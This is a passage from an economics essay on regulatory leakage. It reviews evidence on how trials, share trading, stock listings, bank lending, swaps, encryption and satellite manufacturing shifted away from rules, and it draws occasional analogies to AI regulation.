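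Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, reviewed 93 documents and found only two sources of European evidence on how the regulation affected innovation: an economic model and a voluntary survey of manufacturers. They treat the survey's finding about first launches as evidence of where innovation happens, which goes too far because a company can develop a device in Munich and sell it first in Chicago. The FDA Group, a consultancy, summarised another survey in its newsletter article *New MDR/IVDR Survey Finds Europe's MedTech Innovation Engine is Slowing*. About four in ten manufacturers said they no longer introduced new products in the EU, yet most continued their research there. Just over half said they had cut research in the past five years because of the regulations. If these answers are accurate, Europe has lost early access to new devices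 and some research spending, but there is little sign that laboratories have left.

The EU has responded much as Congress did in 1992. Certifying a device takes a median of 19 to 22 months, and a regulation published in May 2026 sets a maximum time for each stage from February 2027. From 2028, notified bodies must publish how long they take, which will give researchers figures that do not come from manufacturers.

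### Why trials moved abroad

Companies had begun testing drugs abroad before 1992, and from the 1990s they ran a growing share of trials in Eastern Europe, Latin America and Asia. Approval rules were only one reason. Human testing of a drug typically takes five to ten years and involves thousands of patients, according to Cohen and colleagues, so companies save a lot of money by finding patients quickly. In Grennan and Town's data, the larger trials of FDA-approved stents took an extra nine months because recruiting patients took longer. At an industry estimate of $1.6 million a month, the delay cost about $14 million. A country with large hospitals, lower wages and many untreated patients would attract such trials even if its rules were the same as America's.

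Australia has few patients and high wages, so it is a better test of whether rules affect where companies run trials. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews a proposed trial and the sponsor then notifies the national regulator, which does not assess the data. In the United States, a company must submit its evidence to the FDA and wait 30 days before starting. The Australian scheme suits the first tests of a compound in people, which need only a few dozen volunteers and which a small company may be in a hurry to finish before its money runs out. But since 2011 Australia has also refunded part of small companies' research spending in cash, currently up to 43.5%, so a company may choose Australia for a first trial as much for the refund as for the notification scheme.

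China had plenty of patients long before it became a major centre for trials, so patient numbers cannot explain the later growth. Until 2015, companies often waited more than a year for permission to start a trial there. The government then began clearing a backlog of applications, and since 2018 a company has been able to start if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. Removing the delays probably helped, but money and expertise may also explain some of the growth. In the same years, investors were putting far more into Chinese biotechnology, scientists were returning from abroad, and in 2018 the Hong Kong stock exchange opened to drug developers with no revenue. Comparing the number of trials before and after 2015 therefore cannot separate the reform's effect from the effects of these other changes.

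A company applies for approval to the regulator of the market where it wants to sell, wherever it runs its trials. Makers of stents already on sale in Europe still ran large trials for the FDA because European certification did not count toward American approval. The FDA accepts foreign trials if they meet its standards for conduct, it can inspect them, and the results apply to American patients and medical practice. In 2021 Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent sought approval for sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, based on a trial run entirely in China. The trial had compared the drug with chemotherapy alone, although American doctors by then had better treatments. In February 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for requiring further trials, and the agency refused approval the following month.

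## Share trading in Stockholm and stock listings in New York, from 1984

Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 to 1991, and much of the trading in Swedish shares moved to London. The FDA could refuse a drug tested abroad, but the tax gave the Swedish government no similar power over investors who traded abroad.

From January 1984, investors paid a 0.5% tax on each purchase or sale of shares through a Swedish broker. Parliament doubled the rate in July 1986, so an investor who bought shares for 1 million kronor and sold them at the same price owed 20,000 kronor in tax. Barr and Sellin's *Throwing sand in the gears* attributes the tax mainly to the government's need for revenue, but also to trade unions' resentment of high pay in finance. Parliament halved the rate in January 1991 and abolished the tax that December.

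*Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market* (Umlauf, 1993) found that a large proportion of trading moved to London when Sweden doubled its tax on share trading. Share prices and turnover in Stockholm had fallen in response to the tax, but prices were no less volatile, contrary to the theory that such taxes calm speculation.

Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, give trading figures for large Swedish companies' shares in Stockholm, London and New York. Some of these shares were open to foreign owners and others only to Swedes.

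| Stockholm's share of trading | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 61% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| Shares open to foreign owners | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

Stockholm's share of trading in Ericsson, the most heavily traded company, was 23% in 1989. It had risen to 41% by 1992, after the tax ended.

Trading could move at almost no cost because the tax was site-based and applied to the services of Swedish brokers. A foreign investor could buy the same Ericsson shares through a broker in London, where the market was open at the same hours, and Ericsson did not have to move. The shift took several years, perhaps because brokers abroad needed time to build up staff and expertise. In 1987, a group of large American investors paid an average of 1.36% in tax to buy and sell Swedish shares, about two-thirds of the full 2%. By 1990 they paid 0.26%, although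 the official rate had not changed. Their total trading in Swedish shares hardly responded to the tax, so leakage must have been close to complete for these investors.

Foreign investors responded to the tax by moving their trading abroad, but Swedish investors had fewer ways to avoid it. To trade without a Swedish broker, they had to set up a company or residence abroad, and the government charged three times the normal tax on money they moved there. Campbell and Froot conclude that Swedish investors more often responded by trading less.

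The figures on location begin four years after the tax did, so they do not show how much trading London had before it. The set of companies also changes from year to year, and Stockholm's overall share was lower in 1992, after the tax had ended, than in 1988. Some of the trading may have moved for other reasons, or may have been slow to return. Barr and Sellin note that the movement abroad became especially clear after Sweden lifted its controls on taking capital out of the country. The American investors' tax payments are better evidence, because they show how one type of investor learned to avoid an unchanged tax.

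### Taxes that follow the share

A second Swedish tax, on bonds and other debt, lasted from January 1989 to April 1990. Its rate was much lower, at most 0.03% for buying and selling a long-term government bond, but its effect was larger. In the first week, bond trading was about 85% below its average in the summer of 1987, before the government proposed the tax. Trading in futures, contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, was down 98%. The finance ministry had expected 1,500 million kronor a year and collected about 50 million.

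Very little of this trading moved abroad. Investors switched to untaxed Swedish contracts that served much the same purpose, such as private agreements on future interest rates, because these were even cheaper than using a foreign broker.

Britain also taxed share purchases, at 0.5% from October 1986, but it taxed the transfer of legal ownership of a British company's shares rather than a British broker's services. The tax applied wherever investors traded the shares, so it worked more like a sale-based rule. American investors in the same database paid close to the full rate on British shares, and the tax raised £830 million in 1992–93.

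Investors still found ways to avoid the British tax. Some bought American certificates backed by British shares, which accounted for 16% of trading in the second half of 1992, even though the government charged triple tax when someone first converted shares into this form. Others used futures and options or traded less. France's 2012 tax also follows the company, since it applies to the shares of firms headquartered in France. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022) summarise the evidence as a lasting fall in trading of at least 10%, so a tax that investors cannot escape by going abroad can still reduce the activity it covers.

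Dollar deposits had moved to London decades before trading in Swedish shares did. American rules capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits and made them hold part of the money in reserves that earned no interest. Neither rule applied to dollars deposited in London, so banks there could offer better rates, and this "eurodollar" market grew rapidly from the late 1950s. British limits on lending pounds abroad and the Soviet bloc's wish to keep its dollars out of American reach also contributed to the growth. The United States had phased out the interest caps by 1986, but the market continued.

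### Did Sarbanes-Oxley send listings to London?

A company cannot move its stock listing as easily as an investor can change brokers. Still, fear that listings would leave the United States became a political issue there after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, following accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies.

The most contested part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was Section 404, on internal controls. These are the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Managers had to document the controls and assess whether they worked, and an outside auditor had to examine and report on the assessment. Large American companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gave foreign and small companies longer.

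The Act made no general exception for foreign companies listed on American exchanges. An Israeli software company that wanted international investors could avoid the Act by listing in London, while keeping its programmers in Israel and its customers in America. The heads of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, the two main US exchanges, warned that foreign companies were avoiding the Act this way. The London Stock Exchange surveyed 80 companies that had listed there, and 90% of those that had considered listing in the United States said the Act had made London more attractive. But the exchange was using the Act to advertise itself, and it had surveyed only companies that had chosen London.

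*Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2007) counts 960 foreign listings on American exchanges in 2000 and 866 in 2005. That decline seemed to support the critics, but London's Main Market lost a larger share of its foreign listings, which fell from 491 in 1997 to 327 in 2005. London gained only on its Alternative Investment Market (AIM), a lightly regulated exchange for small companies, which had 242 foreign listings by 2005. The median foreign company joining AIM had assets of $11.5 million. Only 5.5% of foreign companies joining Nasdaq, and none joining the New York Stock Exchange, were smaller than that. Most of AIM's growth therefore came from companies that would probably never have listed in New York.

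Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, looked for the companies that might have. They collected 1,503 foreign listings in the two countries from June 1995 to June 2006 and modelled each company's choice using its size, profits, industry, home country and conditions on the exchanges. They left out almost half of the AIM companies because those companies did not meet Nasdaq's entry requirements.

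Large companies choosing between the New York Stock Exchange and London's Main Market were as likely to choose New York after the Act as before. Small companies choosing between Nasdaq and London's AIM became about 28% less likely to list in the United States. The companies that appear to have decided against an American listing were less profitable than those that listed there, less likely to use a major auditor and more often from rich countries. The fixed costs of an audit, like those of proving a drug's efficacy, burden small companies most.

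The Act may also have attracted some companies. Investors in a country with weak courts may worry that a controlling owner will take money out of the business. By accepting strict American rules, the owner can reassure them and raise money more cheaply. Economists call this "bonding", and stricter rules could make it more convincing. Piotroski and Srinivasan found a few companies, nearly all from emerging markets, that listed in the United States although their characteristics suggested they would choose London. Together they were worth $24.6 billion, compared with $36.5 billion for the companies that had apparently passed over the United States. Even if the Act caused all these choices, American exchanges had a net loss of about $12 billion in market value.

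Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2009), in *Has New York become less competitive than London in global markets*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the Act. They attributed the decline in foreign listings to changes in the companies available to list rather than to any loss in the benefits of listing. In their 2007 version, they estimated which kinds of companies had listed from 1990 to 2001, then predicted how many would be listed after 2001 if companies kept making the same choices. For 2002, they predicted at most 3.7% of eligible companies would be listed, but 7.2% were.

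That comparison may be too favourable to New York, because it counts companies that had listed years earlier. Until March 2007, foreign companies found it hard to escape SEC rules even after leaving an American exchange, so some may have stayed only because leaving was pointless. The result also depends on the years used for the prediction. If the prediction is based on companies' choices from 1997 to 2001, American exchanges had fewer listings than predicted by 2005, with a gap of about two percentage points of eligible companies. But London's Main Market had a larger gap, so it is unlikely that large companies were switching from one to the other.

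The researchers also compared the stock market value of foreign companies listed in the United States with that of similar companies that were not. The listed companies were worth 17.5% more on average from 1990 to 2001 and 14.3% more from 2002 to 2005. The difference between the two periods was not statistically significant. A London listing brought no premium in either period. Because these figures are averages, some companies could still have lost value. *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* found that the Act's effects varied with a company's growth and home country, and that the Act may have helped fast-growing companies from poorly governed countries.

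The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Doidge and colleagues excluded companies with assets below $100 million from their main tests, which left only five AIM companies, so they could not have detected the effect that Piotroski and Srinivasan found among small companies. The two studies agree about large companies. The Act probably sent some small foreign listings to London, but there is little evidence that it drove away large ones.

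Neither study covers every response. Piotroski and Srinivasan could not count companies that stayed at home or listed in a third country. They also warn that other events in the same years, such as the EU's adoption of international accounting standards, made London more attractive. American companies could also leave the stock market. In *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley examined whether private or public buyers acquired listed companies, using foreign companies not subject to the Act as a control group. Their results suggest that the Act pushed small American companies off the stock market in its first year but had little effect on larger ones.

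### Staying below the $75 million line

Governments often spare small firms the fixed costs of a rule by setting a size threshold, as some AI laws now do with computing power or revenue. The SEC repeatedly postponed Section 404 for companies with a "public float" (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million. *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance* recounts that Congress made their exemption from the auditor's check permanent in 2010.

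The threshold let researchers compare similar companies with and without the audit. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, found that companies subject to the rule reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but that compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall. In an earlier version of the study, Iliev found that audit fees doubled at small companies in their first year under the rule. Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies subject to the rule produced fewer patents than exempt ones, especially if they were short of money.

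Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies worked to stay exempt, which makes such comparisons less reliable. The researchers compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones, before the Act and from June 2003 to December 2005. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter of their financial year. The SEC measured the float on the last trading day of that quarter, so a temporary fall in the share price could keep a company exempt for another year.

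The larger companies had little reason to shrink, because until December 2005 a company that had crossed the threshold usually had to fall below $25 million in both float and revenue for two years to become exempt. But they were an imperfect control group because they were subject to the audit. If its cost made them invest less too, the study understates how far exempt companies cut investment. Exempt companies reacted less the further they were below the threshold, which strengthens the case that it mattered.

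Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies near a threshold mostly stayed small by replacing shares with debt rather than by changing their operations. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) explains that selling new shares can push a company over the threshold, but borrowing does not count toward the float. Whether companies stay small by borrowing or by cutting investment matters because a company that borrows can still build a factory or develop a product, while one that cuts investment may not.

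Ewens and colleagues used this behaviour to estimate what regulation costs. A company that would naturally have a float of $80 million could avoid the audit by replacing a little over $5 million of shares with debt, which would make it slightly more likely to run into financial trouble. A company with a natural float of $100 million would have to replace over $25 million, and the extra risk might cost it more than the audit. The two costs are equal for a company somewhere in between. The researchers estimated that company's natural float from the number of firms bunched just below the line, and used earlier estimates of the cost of too much debt to put a price on the rule.

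They applied this bunching analysis to three thresholds: $25 million, introduced in 1992 for simpler reporting; the $75 million line; and $700 million, introduced in 2012 for newly listed companies. Unusually many companies were just below each threshold while its rule was in force, but not before or after. Together, the rules cost the median listed company an estimated 4.1% of its market value. The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), estimates the cost of each rule separately at 1.2% or more.

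These costs explain little of the fall in the number of companies joining American stock markets. Among 21,066 companies backed by venture capital, an average of 0.95% a year went public after 2000. Ewens and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 0.96% without Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of these companies were small enough to be exempt from the audit. Removing all the costs they measured would have raised the rate to 1.4%, which accounts for 7.4% of the decline since before 2000. Their method leaves out rules that apply to companies of every size, so the total effect of regulation could be larger. It also counts what a company will give up to avoid a rule, but not any benefit to outside investors from more reliable accounts.

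A threshold can also discourage firms from developing new products. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on extra duties under labour law, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the proportion of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their products grew, firms just below the threshold also increased their innovation less than other firms did.

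They fitted a growth model to these patterns and estimated that the threshold lowers innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. That total is less certain than the drop near the threshold, because the model has to extrapolate from firms near the threshold to the rest of the economy. The loss was confined to incremental innovations. An improvement that would take a firm from 48 employees to 52 may not be worth the extra duties, but a breakthrough that would take it to 500 probably is.

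## Bank rules after the 2008 crisis and the lending that escaped them

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made banks hold more capital, the money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Trading in Swedish shares had moved to London to escape a tax, but lending can escape bank rules without leaving the country because firms other than banks also make loans.

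Suppose a bank subject to capital rules offers a builder a loan at 5.0%, and a lender outside those rules offers one at 5.2%. The builder chooses the bank. If a stricter capital rule raises the bank's rate to 5.3%, the builder switches lenders, and the loan goes ahead in the same town. The other lender only needs a rate between the bank's old rate and its new one. Customers could switch in the same way if a safety rule covered some AI developers but not others. How much activity escapes a rule therefore depends on how many close substitutes it doesn't cover and how far they can expand.

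### Foreign branches in Britain

The clearest measurement of leakage in lending comes from Britain in the decade before the crisis. From 1998 to 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's bank regulator, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it supervised. The minimum averaged 10.8% of risk-weighted assets and ranged from 8% to 23%. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used confidential records of these minimums to study how lending responded when the FSA changed them.

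The FSA's requirements covered 48 British-owned banks and 56 British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not 173 branches of foreign banks. A subsidiary is a separate company, while a branch is legally part of its foreign parent. The regulator in the parent's home country set the capital requirement for a branch, usually at 8%. So two foreign banks in London could lend to the same companies under different rules.

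When the FSA raised a bank's minimum capital requirement by one percentage point, growth in the bank's lending to non-financial companies fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. The banks adjusted by lending less rather than raising more capital.

The FSA does not seem to have raised the minimum specifically for banks whose loans were going bad, and which would therefore have lent less anyway. Changes in loan write-offs, the only measure of loan quality the researchers had, did not predict changes in the minimum. The FSA's reviews also concentrated on how banks were organised and reported their risks, not on their loans. Aiyar and colleagues adjusted for loan demand too, using employment growth in the industries each bank lent to.

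The branches' response was harder to isolate, because all lenders tend to lend more to a booming industry. For each branch, the researchers built a reference group of regulated banks, weighted towards those lending to the same industries. They then used instrumental variables to pick out the part of the change in that group's lending that changes in capital requirements could explain. When higher requirements cut the regulated banks' lending growth by 1 percentage point, the branches' lending growth rose by about 3 points.

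That sounds like more than full replacement, but the branches were much smaller. The average regulated bank had £9.5 billion of loans to non-financial companies and the average branch £0.63 billion. The calculation has three steps:

1. The 104 regulated banks together lent 104 × £9.5 billion = £988 billion, so a 1% cut removes £9.9 billion.
2. The 173 branches together lent 173 × £0.63 billion = £109 billion, so a 3% rise adds £3.3 billion.
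3. Leakage is the amount added divided by the amount removed, or 3.3 ÷ 9.9, which is about one-third.

When a tighter requirement cut regulated banks' lending by £100, combined lending by the two groups therefore fell by about £67. Across six versions of the regression, the branches' response ranged from 2.7 to 3.3 points, which puts leakage between 30% and 36% before allowing for sampling error.

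When one regulated bank cut lending, other regulated banks did not detectably lend more. Aiyar and colleagues attribute this to regulated banks' higher minimum capital requirements, which gave foreign banks' branches a cost advantage. Early results from a companion study suggested that foreign banks with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and that this leakage was larger than between unrelated lenders. The Californian manufacturers with spare plants in other states could similarly shift work within the company.

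One-third is probably a lower bound, because the study did not count loans made from abroad or bonds that companies sold to investors. But for many borrowers these are poor substitutes, since small companies are hard for distant lenders to assess and few of them can sell bonds.

Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the crisis, includes a reciprocity rule. When one country makes banks hold extra capital during a boom, regulators elsewhere apply the same increase to their own banks' lending in that country. A German bank's London branch, for example, would face the British increase through its German regulator. The rule removes foreign branches' advantage over domestic banks, but it does not cover lenders that are not banks.

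### American mortgages from lenders that are not banks

Many American mortgages moved to non-bank lenders, often called shadow banks, which take no deposits and do not have to meet bank capital requirements. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Some of the fastest-growing lenders handled applications almost entirely online, so they might have taken business from banks even if the rules had not changed.

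Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to separate the two explanations. They began with four burdens that grew after the crisis: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, and the closure of one federal supervisor, whose banks passed to another. Each burden affected some banks, and therefore some local markets, more than others. In difference-in-differences comparisons, banks retreated most from the markets where they were most exposed to these burdens, and non-banks filled part of the gap.

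To separate the effects of regulation and technology on non-banks' growth, the researchers sorted lenders into banks, traditional non-banks and online non-banks. Traditional non-banks worked much as banks did but under lighter rules, so their gains against banks point to regulation. Online non-banks operated under the same light rules but used different technology, so their gains against traditional non-banks point to technology. The researchers fitted a model of borrowers' choices to lenders' market shares and interest rates, then used it to estimate how much non-banks would have grown if only regulation or only technology had changed. They estimated that regulation accounted for about 60% of the growth and technology for about 30%. Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* reports figures of up to 55% and 35% from a 2017 draft, so the split changed only slightly before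 publication.

The 60% is the share of non-banks' growth attributed to bank regulation, not the leakage rate, which is the share of banks' lost lending that moved to non-banks. If rules reduced bank lending by $100 billion and non-banks took over $50 billion of it, the leakage rate would be 50%. If non-banks had grown by $83 billion in total, that same $50 billion would be 60% of their growth. The estimate is also broader than the effect of written rules, because the model measures the burden on banks by the business they gave up. It may therefore include the effect of banks' own caution after heavy losses.

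The non-banks could expand partly because the US government supported the market where they sold their mortgages. A lender without deposits needs to sell each mortgage quickly to pay for the next one. According to Chicago Booth, the online lenders relied almost entirely on support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies behind much of the mortgage market. In a later paper, originally called *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues simulated changes in this resale market, such as those caused by a central bank's bond purchases. These market changes affected lending significantly more than changes in capital requirements did. If Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had stopped buying, tighter bank rules would probably have shifted less lending to non-banks and reduced total mortgage lending more.

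### Lending and risk-taking abroad

Banks can also respond to rules at home by lending more in other countries. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked the loans and investments of banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They matched these figures with three worldwide surveys of bank regulation.

Banks' foreign business grew faster when their home country had strict rules and the receiving country had light ones. The average flow between two countries grew by 2.9% a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the strictness of capital rules in the banks' home country added about 1.05 percentage points to that growth, while the same increase in the receiving country reduced it by 0.77 points. Stricter audits, disclosure rules and supervision showed similar patterns.

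Light rules attracted much less money than good legal protection for lenders. The country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities could expect inflows to grow 2.6 percentage points a year faster than the country with the most. A one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' legal rights was associated with growth about 6 points faster. Differences in regulation also mattered more when the receiving country was rich and had strong property rights. Houston and colleagues take these results as some reassurance against a "race to the bottom", because a country cannot attract much foreign lending just by abolishing its rules.

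Governments may have changed their rules because money was already arriving or leaving, rather than the rules causing the money to move. The researchers tried to rule this out by predicting each country's regulations from characteristics such as latitude, ethnic diversity and years of independence. The results held, but these characteristics could affect bank lending in other ways, such as through trade. The figures also classify loans by the bank's nationality. A loan from an American bank's London office to a British bank counts as a flow from the United States to Britain, even if the money never left London.

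A study of where 301 large banks had foreign offices in 2008 gives more direct evidence. Banks from strictly regulated countries were more likely to own subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules. Subsidiaries matter most here because they operate under the host country's rules, while the home country's rules often still cover loans that head office makes abroad. The study did not measure whether home operations shrank, so it does not show whether banks relocated work or only expanded abroad.

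Tighter rules at home may also make banks less careful abroad. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat’s away the mice will play*, studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 companies in 16 countries. Banks had lower lending standards abroad when their home countries restricted their activities more tightly and, to a lesser degree, required more capital. The pattern was stronger where home supervision was less efficient.

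Lower standards abroad also went with lower barriers to opening a bank at home, which is a looser rule, so strictness at home is too simple an explanation for risk-taking abroad. Pressure on profits could explain both results, since new competitors and restrictions on profitable business each give a bank a reason to seek higher returns elsewhere. The link with supervision suggests that a home regulator can limit the problem by watching what its banks do in other countries.

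Whether banks move lending abroad also depends on the kind of rule. A limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house applies only to loans in the country that sets it. Euro-area banks shifted lending abroad when their home countries tightened local rules of this kind, but cut lending abroad when those countries raised capital requirements for the bank itself. The second result conflicts with what Houston and colleagues found for capital rules, so it remains uncertain whether higher capital requirements increase or reduce lending abroad.

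### Swaps booked in London

American banks found they could put swaps outside a rule more cheaply by changing which part of the company signed the contract. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange future payments, such as a fixed interest rate for one that varies with the market. Losses on swaps and similar contracts had spread through the financial system in 2008, so the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required dealers to trade most swaps on open platforms and pass them through clearinghouses, which stand between the two parties and pay if one of them fails.

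The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps, had to decide how far the Act reached abroad. Its July 2013 guidance gave a bank's foreign affiliate less scrutiny if the American parent did not guarantee the affiliate's trades. A guarantee commits the parent to pay if the affiliate cannot.

Banks first tried arranging trades in the United States and recording them at foreign affiliates. ABI's *Wall Street Bid on Cross-Border Swaps Quashed by U.S. Regulator* reports that they relied on footnote 513 of the CFTC's guidance. The agency moved to stop this a few months later. By the spring of 2014, the largest dealers were instead removing the parent company's guarantee from their foreign affiliates, according to Treasury & Risk's *Are Banks Evading U.S. Trading Rules* (2014). The affiliates could then trade with other dealers without following the American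 rules on price competition.

*U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), a Reuters investigation, reports that analysts noticed hundreds of billions of dollars of trades by American banks seemed to have vanished from the data. The banks had changed a few words in some contracts and shifted other trades to affiliates in London. Levinson found that by December 2014, some American swaps markets had lost 95% of their trading volume in less than two years. That figure covers only the worst-affected markets and has no control group. But the change in contract wording leaves little doubt that much of the trading disappeared because banks were avoiding U.S. rules.

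The legal home of the contracts moved. Some people in the market told Levinson that the American parents would still have to cover their affiliates' losses. If other dealers accepted contracts without a guarantee on much the same terms, they presumably expected the parent to pay anyway. In that case, the United States was still exposed to much of the risk from the trades after losing much of its oversight of them.

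Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, made a similar point in September 2014, while his agency was consulting other American regulators about the practice. He told American Banker, in *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*, that activity abroad could endanger the dealers' American parent companies even if it complied with the rules. Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* reports that Massad later proposed applying CFTC rules to large American banks' foreign units whether or not the parent guaranteed their trades. A bank can remove a guarantee by deleting a few words, but it would have to sell the affiliate to escape a rule based on ownership. In October 2016 the CFTC proposed a rule that would have closed the remaining ways to avoid its rules, but had not completed it when President Trump took office the following January.

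### A testing scheme that attracted investors

Closer contact with a regulator can also make a firm more attractive to investors. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "regulatory sandbox", where financial start-ups test new products on a limited number of real customers under the regulator's supervision. Firms get advice on how the rules apply to them, and sometimes temporary relief from particular requirements, but they must agree safeguards for their customers.

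*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, relative to firms that had not entered. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and obtain patents.

The regulator chose which applicants to admit, so the firms it picked might have attracted investors anyway. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing early entrants with firms admitted in later groups. Their evidence suggests that the scheme helped by giving investors more information about the firms and by lowering the cost and uncertainty of regulation. Stern's study of medical devices had also found that uncertainty about a regulator's demands slowed the first company to seek approval.

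Much of the benefit may have come from selection itself, if investors treated admission as a mark of quality. A scheme that admitted every applicant would lose that advantage. Some of the money might also have otherwise gone to start-ups outside the scheme, in which case the 15% overstates the industry's total gain.

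## Encryption, satellites, stem cells and Bitcoin mining, 1990s to 2021

Governments have also tried to control particular technologies by limiting exports, attaching conditions to research money or banning an activity outright. The evidence on most of these controls is weaker than the evidence on the bank rules. Only the American limits on stem cell funding have an econometric estimate with a comparison group. Estimates for satellites rest on industry counts and companies' own reports of lost sales. Bitcoin mining has monthly figures for computing power by country, but miners can disguise their location. The evidence on encryption is mainly the rules, the software that companies wrote to satisfy them and the security flaws that followed.

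### Weaker encryption for foreign customers

In the early 1990s, American companies could not legally export most products with strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) explains that exportable products had to use keys short enough for an eavesdropper to find by trying every possibility. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A typical 40-bit export key had about a trillion possible values, while the 128-bit keys available to Americans had about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

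Companies responded by making two versions of their browsers, one with strong encryption for American users and one with weaker encryption for foreigners, according to Security Innovation's *FREAK encryption vulnerability exposes secure communications* (2015). Websites had to work with both, so the designers of SSL, the system that protected web connections, gave it an "export mode" that either side could request. A browser began each connection by listing the encryption methods it supported, and the website chose one that both could use. The same online shop could therefore give a customer in Ohio stronger encryption than a customer in Paris.

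This was the opposite of the Brussels effect. A second version of a browser cost little to make because it differed mainly in key length, and American customers had no reason to accept the weaker one.

The limit applied to exports from the United States, so programmers elsewhere could supply the customers that American companies could not. In Australia, Eric Young co-wrote a free, full-strength implementation of SSL that became the basis of OpenSSL, now one of the most widely used encryption libraries. In 1999 the American company RSA hired Young and his co-author for a new Australian subsidiary that could sell strong encryption abroad. RSA moved some development abroad to avoid the limit, but this one example does not show how much business American companies lost.

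The US government moved encryption from the arms-export rules to the Commerce Department's control in 1996, and relaxed the limits on mass-market and open-source software in 2000. *Encryption and the Consequences of Public Policy*, a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, gives two reasons for the change: online commerce needed strong encryption, and the government couldn't control the software people distributed over the internet.

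Export mode outlived the rule because developers left it in their software, often to keep old systems working. In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited it:

1. An attacker placed between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
2. The website replies with a weak key of 512 bits. (This type of key needs to be longer than the ones that scramble the data.)
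3. The browser accepts the weak key because of a programming error, although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker breaks the key, then reads or alters everything that passes between the two.

The researchers broke a key in about eight hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing. Apple and Microsoft software had the flaw, so it endangered Americans as well as the foreigners companies had designed the weak version for. The conference slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* report that 10% of popular websites were vulnerable to FREAK. Two similar attacks, Logjam and DROWN, threatened 8% and 25% of popular sites over the following year.

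Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, blames FREAK on the interaction between the two modes, since each worked correctly on its own. Building two versions thus did much more harm than had seemed likely in the 1990s, mostly to people who had no part in the decision.

### Satellites without American parts

In March 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress had ordered the change after two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China find out why its rockets carrying American-built satellites had failed. Under ITAR, a manufacturer needed approval even to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer.

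The rules also applied to foreign satellites that contained controlled American parts. From 2002 the French company Alcatel marketed "ITAR-free" satellites, which it said contained no such parts. Its share of the world market rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*.

The most cited figures on American losses come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), written with the Commerce Department.

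| American share of the world market | Before the change | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% |
| Geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–98) | 62% |

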